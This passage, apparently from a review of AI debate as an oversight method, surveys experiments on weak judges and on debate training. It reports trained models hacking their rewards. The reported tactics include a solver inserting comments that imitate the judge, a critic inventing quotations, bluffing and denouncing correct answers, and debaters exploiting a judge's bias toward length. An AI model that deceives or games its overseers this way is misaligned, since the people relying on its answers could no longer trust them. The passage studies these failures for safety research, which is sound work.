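Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a law. The first gain in the table also falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems alone and did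 not, so that level cannot be just the share of problems a judge can solve alone.

Argument after the opening statements added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The gain came from the critic's first assessment, which mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. In this setting, debate seems to work because the critic is better at finding mistakes, and persuasive skill in the rebuttals seems neither to help nor to hurt.

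Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step before the judge decided. For one pair of debaters, the weakest judge was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than after an ordinary debate, while two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the debate that the weakest could not.

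### Selecting arguments against the judge

These studies measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but developers who train a debater care more about whether its own answers improve. The research group Arcadia Alignment measured this directly in 2026 by selecting solutions that won debates and checking how many were correct.

For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 50,000 texts in total. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was correct after reading the arguments. The researchers could then work backward from the end, as in the holiday example, with stronger or weaker selection on each side. If they rank a pool of $N$ solutions from worst to best by the judge's estimates, the best of $n$ random draws is the solution with rank $r$ with probability

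$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the one the judge likes most has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$.

The team first let the judge choose among solutions without hearing any arguments. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct, so skill at pleasing this judge helped false answers more than true ones. But optimising against a weak judge is not always harmful, since the same kind of selection raised accuracy on logic puzzles by about 20 percentage points.

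Adding a critic reversed the decline on programming problems. Selecting the strongest critiques made no significant further difference, though the researchers could not rule out a small effect. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly because the researchers could average the judge's estimates over them, and much less because they could pick the most damaging one.

Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles. On formal mathematical proofs, however, letting the proposer answer the critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The rebuttal helped wrong solutions more than right ones, even though the judge could see the whole proof.

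One programming problem illustrates what makes a critique effective. A wrong program uses a simple formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critic tests the formula on a centre with two neighbours. It calculates 6 steps, the same as the formula, so it finds no counterexample. The judge still gives the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic gives 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate falls to zero.

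The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three more steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge rewarded a confident counterexample without checking the arithmetic, so it might also have accepted a confident but false objection to a correct program.

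On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection produced better counterexamples and improved accuracy. On another, where even the best critic could not compute a counterexample, stronger selection reduced accuracy. This fits the earlier argument about refutation probability, since competition helps true answers only when the opponent can find the flaw in a false one.

The experiment covers 28 problems whose answers a computer can check. The researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. As a result, critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of them. Debaters who could reason privately before speaking might gain more from competition.

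### Human and model judges

How persuasive an argument is depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with people and weaker models as judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again afterwards.

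| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. A lone adviser, again assigned a side by the researchers, did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

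The human and model judges started from very different positions, so the contrast between them is less simple than the paper's title suggests. People knew little about the topics, while most of the models could already pick the right answer, which left little room for a debate to improve their accuracy. Even after a debate, people were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and much less accurate than most of the models had been before one.

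Carro and colleagues also instructed half of the model judges to hold false beliefs, which brought the models' starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than two points. Some models can therefore correct themselves through debate, although an instruction to believe something false only roughly imitates a person's mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief the researchers had given it, right or wrong.

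In another experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Outvoted judges who had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in this setting, contrary to the premise of debate. With panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and the rates were 19% and 26% respectively.

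This is only indirect evidence against debate, because the participants were judges under pressure from a majority rather than debaters trying to win over a neutral judge. As the paper notes, the models may also have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly. But the result shows that the choice of judges can change which side gains from an exchange of arguments. An advantage for the honest side measured with one judge may not carry over to another, so developers who test debate with human judges but train debaters with a model judge cannot assume the results will match.

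### How far selection is from optimal play

None of these studies computes optimal play. Researchers could search every move in the digit game, where only a few pixels are revealed, but nobody can search every argument in ordinary language. The honest advantage under optimal play could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one, since a better honest debater might increase it and a better liar might reduce it.

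Selection is also a weak substitute for training. Suppose a model would write a certain misleading argument once in a thousand attempts. However well the argument works on the judge, it has about a 1% chance of appearing among ten samples and a 5% chance among fifty. Training could make it the model's usual argument. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't teach the model a trick that works on this judge whatever the question. Arcadia Alignment expects that training might.

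Training may also improve the honest and dishonest sides at different rates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that convincing a judge of the truth appears considerably harder to learn than exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, an advantage for the honest side that grows under light selection could shrink under longer training.

Michael and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their judges may have been right 84% of the time partly because the dishonest debaters never found their best strategies or gave up too easily. Researchers cannot settle this by reading the transcripts, because they would have to invent the missing strategy and guess whether it would have fooled the judge. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers need to put much more optimisation pressure on debaters, so that dishonest ones can find such strategies if they exist.

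## Does training to win produce true answers or exploit the judge?

Several studies have put more pressure on debaters by training them to win. The main danger is *judge exploitation*, or winning by triggering the judge's systematic errors. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Debaters with assigned sides

The first training studies assigned each debater an answer to defend, on a question about a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't see. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of the language model Claude 2 this way. Two copies each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The winner's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer, and the loser's reward was minus that margin. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the true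 answers to 1,586 questions.

On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to use arguments better. The first judge's scores average over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters at each stage, so the improvement came from training the judge rather than from stronger debaters. The strength of the debaters had no strong effect on accuracy.

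Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debates and then kept fixed. The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each turn in training, a debater wrote two speeches, played the debate to its end from each, and learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

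The trained debater won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before self-play training. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the researchers never used true answers to reward the debaters. They also trained consultants for comparison. After training, the judge sided with the consultants 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before. Trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in the first. Debaters' win rates under a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, correlated closely with those under the original judge (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what works on the original judge in particular.

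Refutation seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was just as accurate after single-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, as after longer ones. Arnesen and colleagues think competition helped partly because a judge who sees both sides is harder to exploit during training. Irving and colleagues had hoped for a stronger benefit, that debaters would expose each other's lies.

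Neither study can show whether debate training improves a debater's own answers, because the researchers chose the answers.

### A critic against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), by Kenton, Janzer, Greig, Teh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removed the assigned sides. Alice solved competition mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right, and its weights stayed fixed.

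The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results. After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, so the accuracy of that answer is the accuracy of the trained verdict.

For comparison, the team trained Alice alone against the same judge, which is ordinary *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). In a third version, a program rewarded her when her answers matched the true ones.

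| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The absolute gain is only about two percentage points. Even when rewarded for matching the true answers, the model got 22.7% of problems wrong, so most of the errors remaining after debate training were probably on problems it had not learned to solve.

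The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and so can't tell when to stop training. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

The team also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let $d_1$ be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Let $d_2$ be the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of rejected solutions that are right. For a judge who does better than chance,

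$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{d_1 d_2}.$$

This is a useful warning sign. Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems both early and late in training but learns to make her wrong solutions more convincing.

| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

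The judge still looks fairly accurate late in training, but only because most solutions are right. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when she trained with Bob.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, she didn't learn to do this, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

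A trick like this works on almost any problem, whereas finding the right answer takes different mathematics each time. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at finding right answers. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

Other judges have similar weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained on school mathematics problems easily learned to exploit judges that had no special training. They did this with ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer can't rely on telltale phrases to detect it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges that reason before they decide. Models trained against these judges learned to write adversarial outputs that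 scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge and on a common benchmark. This matters for debate because the DeepMind team suggests, in its blog post on the study, that a stronger judge could replace the true answers on subjective tasks.

The statistical evidence for the two-point gain is weaker than it looks. The team pooled four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, compared them with three runs of Alice alone, and had only one run with the true answers. If that last run's accuracy is really 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate recovered 65% of the gap rather than 45%. The team gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

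Debate training was also slower, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning would delay exploitation even if Bob contributed nothing. Alice's accuracy stopped changing after about 40% of the steps, which suggests the effect was more than a delay, but a comparison with Alice trained alone and equally slowly would be more convincing.

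### Extra turns and bad instructions

The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than fifty words. When Alice argued alone, she learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more, bringing accuracy nearly to the level of the two-turn debate with the normal judge. In preliminary tests, this third turn did not help the normal judge, apparently because Bob's critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

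This supports the idea that debate can make up for a weak judge, but in the two-turn version Bob mostly bluffed. He made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. In the three-turn version, Alice answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The verdicts still improved, perhaps because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics once Alice could dispute Bob's claims.

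In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and sometimes even mentioned the instruction in her solution. During training she learned to ignore it, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without Bob. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. The team calls this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been told to deceive.

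Bob's instructions had just as little effect. The standard prompt told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. This is because his reward gives him nothing for agreeing when the judge accepts a correct solution, while a petty objection may win him a vote or two. A second prompt, which told him to argue as strongly as possible against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

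The team doesn't regard this as a failure. In the blog post, they compare Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whatever the facts, and they accept that Bob may lie. They see Bob as a tool for training Alice, and only her first answer has to be honest. This is a narrower goal than that of Irving and colleagues, who wanted both debaters to be honest.

### When the critic exploits the judge

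The positive results depend on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost all problems because the judge was biased towards long arguments, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind team concludes that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the debaters.

If Bob, the critic, nearly always wins, Alice has little to learn from, because she improves only if right solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose right solutions win 90% of the time and wrong ones 40%. About five debates of each kind would show a difference at the usual 95% level. If Bob cuts these rates to 5% and 3%, Alice's reward is almost entirely noise, and it takes about 740 debates of each kind to show a difference.

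The team limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward if he wrote more. His private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit may also force Bob to leave out some mistakes, because they take more than 150 words to explain. In the earlier bound, a limit lowers the risk of honesty $a$, because Bob has less room to overwhelm a right solution, but it may also lower the refutation probability $b$. The best limit depends on the judge and the task, and the team could check its choices against an answer key. On a subjective task, a developer would notice that Bob was winning too often, but couldn't tell how many of those wins he deserved.

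The order of the turns adds to the imbalance. Bob reads Alice's solution before he attacks it, so she has to write one that will survive any attack he thinks of. The team sees some benefit in this because it sets a high standard for Alice.

Bob seems to have more trouble persuading the judge than finding mistakes. In a separate experiment, the team used the true answers to train him on solutions from a model that did not change. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for him to learn much from or too hard to change. Improving the critic might therefore help little unless the judge also improves.

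Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got more mixed results. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. He condemned every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, Bob agreed with Alice and then denounced her solution in the final turn, when she could no longer answer. Bob misled a stronger judge in the same way, but more slowly.

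The DeepMind team attributes the contrast mainly to the tasks and models.

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within the starting model's ability |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning limited to 768 tokens |
| Critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to several hundred words |
| Alice's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
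| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer | Became less reliable |

The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, but the limit on its reasoning artificially weakened it, so some of its later improvement may have been a recovery of ability it already had. The DeepMind team also updated all of its model's weights and used more capable models. The length of the critiques may matter at least as much, since DeepMind's own Bob exploited the judge when it could write freely. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

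Alice improved while the judge got worse. This is possible because a judge who rejects 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones still rewards her more often for being right. Her accuracy can rise as long as the gap between those rates is large enough to learn from. In DeepMind's unrestricted runs, the gap presumably became too small.

In both experiments, Bob, the critic, learned to exploit the judge when given enough room. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this research, call debate a promising training method but say that preventing judge exploitation is an open challenge.

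Results also differ on whether Bob needs training. When Arcadia Alignment selected the best of several solutions, an untrained critic worked about as well as an optimised one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. This may be because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives Alice little chance to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, while long training lets her learn them. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a trained critic might matter only once Alice has started to exploit an untrained one.

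### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover bets against the estimator's probabilities for the prover's sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that the models "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or settle on uninformative play. They conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what models can learn from gradient-based training, and that the mismatch is structural, not merely a matter of scale.

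Guan and Hou's measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and they debated questions from QuALITY. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, and Alice's weights changed only every fifth round, so she had about 20 updates. A penalty also discouraged her from moving far from the original model. The KL divergence, which compares her output probabilities with the original model's, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou say that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved much the same. Because Alice barely changed, she had not converged to a new strategy, degenerate or otherwise.

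Bob did not learn either. His accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities did not steadily improve. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, he gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the story. Alice's sub-claims in that debate had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, which left the players with little to learn.

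The training also departed from the original protocol, in which people judge only the final sub-claim and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Guan and Hou had stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the sub-claims as true or false, and trained Bob to match these labels. Training on labels should push Bob towards sensible probabilities too. In the earlier example with one unknown flaw among ten sub-claims, it would teach him to say 90% for each. But it requires the answers that debate is meant to do without, and it removes the direct contest between Alice and Bob.

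Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn in short runs. The run with the larger model took four days for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, that their debates were shallow and that they didn't test for obfuscated arguments. Their results show that prover-estimator debate is hard to set up with small models. To test for a structural mismatch, researchers would need debaters who clearly get better at winning but still give false answers to questions that have robust arguments. Guan and Hou plan to start their future work with reliable labels and a well-trained Bob, which would be a good first step.

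### What a stable win rate can hide

Suppose Alice and Bob each win half of their debates for the last thousand training steps. They may have reached an equilibrium, but they may also be improving at the same rate or cycling through the same strategies. Their win rate would be the same in all three cases.

The DeepMind team therefore used *cross-play*, in which a debater from one stage of training faces opponents from other stages. They paired each saved version of Alice with versions of Bob from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. If a later Alice does better against the same Bob, she has improved. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for about the first 25%. After those points, the team saw no consistent progress and no clear cycles.

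Cross-play results are better evidence than a flat win rate. In a cycle, each debater would keep beating the other's slightly older versions without making lasting progress, and cross-play should show that unless the cycle is very slow. But all the opponents come from the same training run, so if no version of Bob ever tried a certain objection, cross-play can't reveal that it would have worked.

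A more demanding test, much like the one Buhl and colleagues propose, freezes one debater and trains a fresh opponent to beat it. Because the frozen debater doesn't change, ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this test for board and card games. The test estimates how far a pair of players is from equilibrium by how much each could gain from a better strategy.

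In debate, let $g_B$ be the increase in Bob's win rate when the best possible opponent replaces him against a frozen Alice, and let $g_A$ be the same for Alice against a frozen Bob. The sum $g_A + g_B$, which game theorists call *NashConv*, is zero at an exact equilibrium. It also gives a slightly sharper version of the earlier bound on the share of false answers. Bob can gain at most $g_B$ and Alice at most $g_A$, so the same steps lead to

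$$f \le \frac{a + g_A + g_B}{b}.$$

For example, suppose Bob wins 20% of debates and a fresh Bob wins 28%, while a fresh Alice raises her win rate from 80% to 83%. The two gains add up to 0.11. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, at most 22% of answers would be false if these fresh opponents were the best possible.

The trained opponent may not find the best possible response, so the test gives only a lower estimate of the distance from equilibrium. In poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a player who always calls, and it found only 69% of the possible gain even though that strategy is very simple. Against a player who moves at random, it found 99%.

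Ordinary matches can be even more misleading. In a small poker game, a strong player beat a trained one by 0.72 points a game. Opponents trained specifically to beat the losing player gained a total of 4.46 points across the two seats, about three times what one would expect from the match result.

Go provides a more dramatic example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that had learned through self-play and was stronger than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well in general. Human experts could learn to use the same method. The weakness remained even after KataGo's developers had trained it against such attacks. Debaters who seem unbeatable in self-play could have similar weaknesses.

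Self-play can still reduce exploitability. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker became harder to exploit as self-play training went on. Measuring exploitability several times during debate training would show whether the debaters are getting closer to equilibrium or have only stopped changing.

None of the debate studies described here reports such a test. DeepMind's experiment with a frozen Alice came close, but it rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The test would have to reward Bob for the judge's votes against Alice and use a frozen Alice from a finished debate run. Starting the fresh Bob from a different model would also help, since a copy of the old Bob may overlook the same objections. Timbers and colleagues recommend recording how much training the opponent needs to win, because a debater who loses only after the opponent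 has trained for a long time is stronger than one who loses immediately.

### Which exploits a better opponent would expose

Even optimal debaters would exploit some flaws in the judge. If the judge favours long critiques regardless of content, and Alice gets no reply, an optimal Bob will write long critiques. Every solution will then lose, whether or not it is correct, so the verdict under optimal play is worthless and better training only brings the debaters closer to it. Fixing this requires changing the judge or the rules, as the DeepMind team did with its word limit.

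Other exploits work only because the opponent is missing or weak, so training against more skilled opponents brings the verdict closer to the truth. Alice's imitation of the judge is probably one of them, since it took over when she trained alone and did not develop when Bob was there to criticise her. Whether an exploit needs a weak opponent can also depend on the rules. If Bob invents a quotation in the final turn, Alice can't correct it, however skilled she is, but if the rules give her a rebuttal, she can point to what she actually wrote.

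The fresh-opponent test can help distinguish the two, but only if researchers measure Bob's wins separately for true and false answers. As an invented example, suppose a frozen Alice answers 75% of questions correctly.

| Opponent | True answers defeated | False answers defeated | Bob's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Fresh Bob who finds real flaws | 12% | 75% | 28% |
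| Fresh Bob who exploits the judge | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| Fresh Bob who finds nothing new | 10% | 40% | 18% |

A Bob who finds real flaws shows that Alice's false answers had been winning only because the original Bob was too weak. Training her against the new Bob should help, because a true answer now raises her chance of winning by 63 percentage points, up from 30. The Bob who exploits the judge wins far more often, but against him a true answer raises her chance by only 5 points. Alice would learn less from him than from the original Bob, even though his high win rate shows that the original pair was far from equilibrium.

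If the fresh Bob finds nothing new, Alice's remaining false answers may exploit a weakness in the judge that no opponent can overcome, or the fresh Bob may not have trained long enough. Researchers could repeat the test with stronger opponents and longer training to make the second explanation less likely. On questions without known answers, they can measure only Bob's overall win rate, and a rise could mean that he has found real flaws or learned to exploit the judge.
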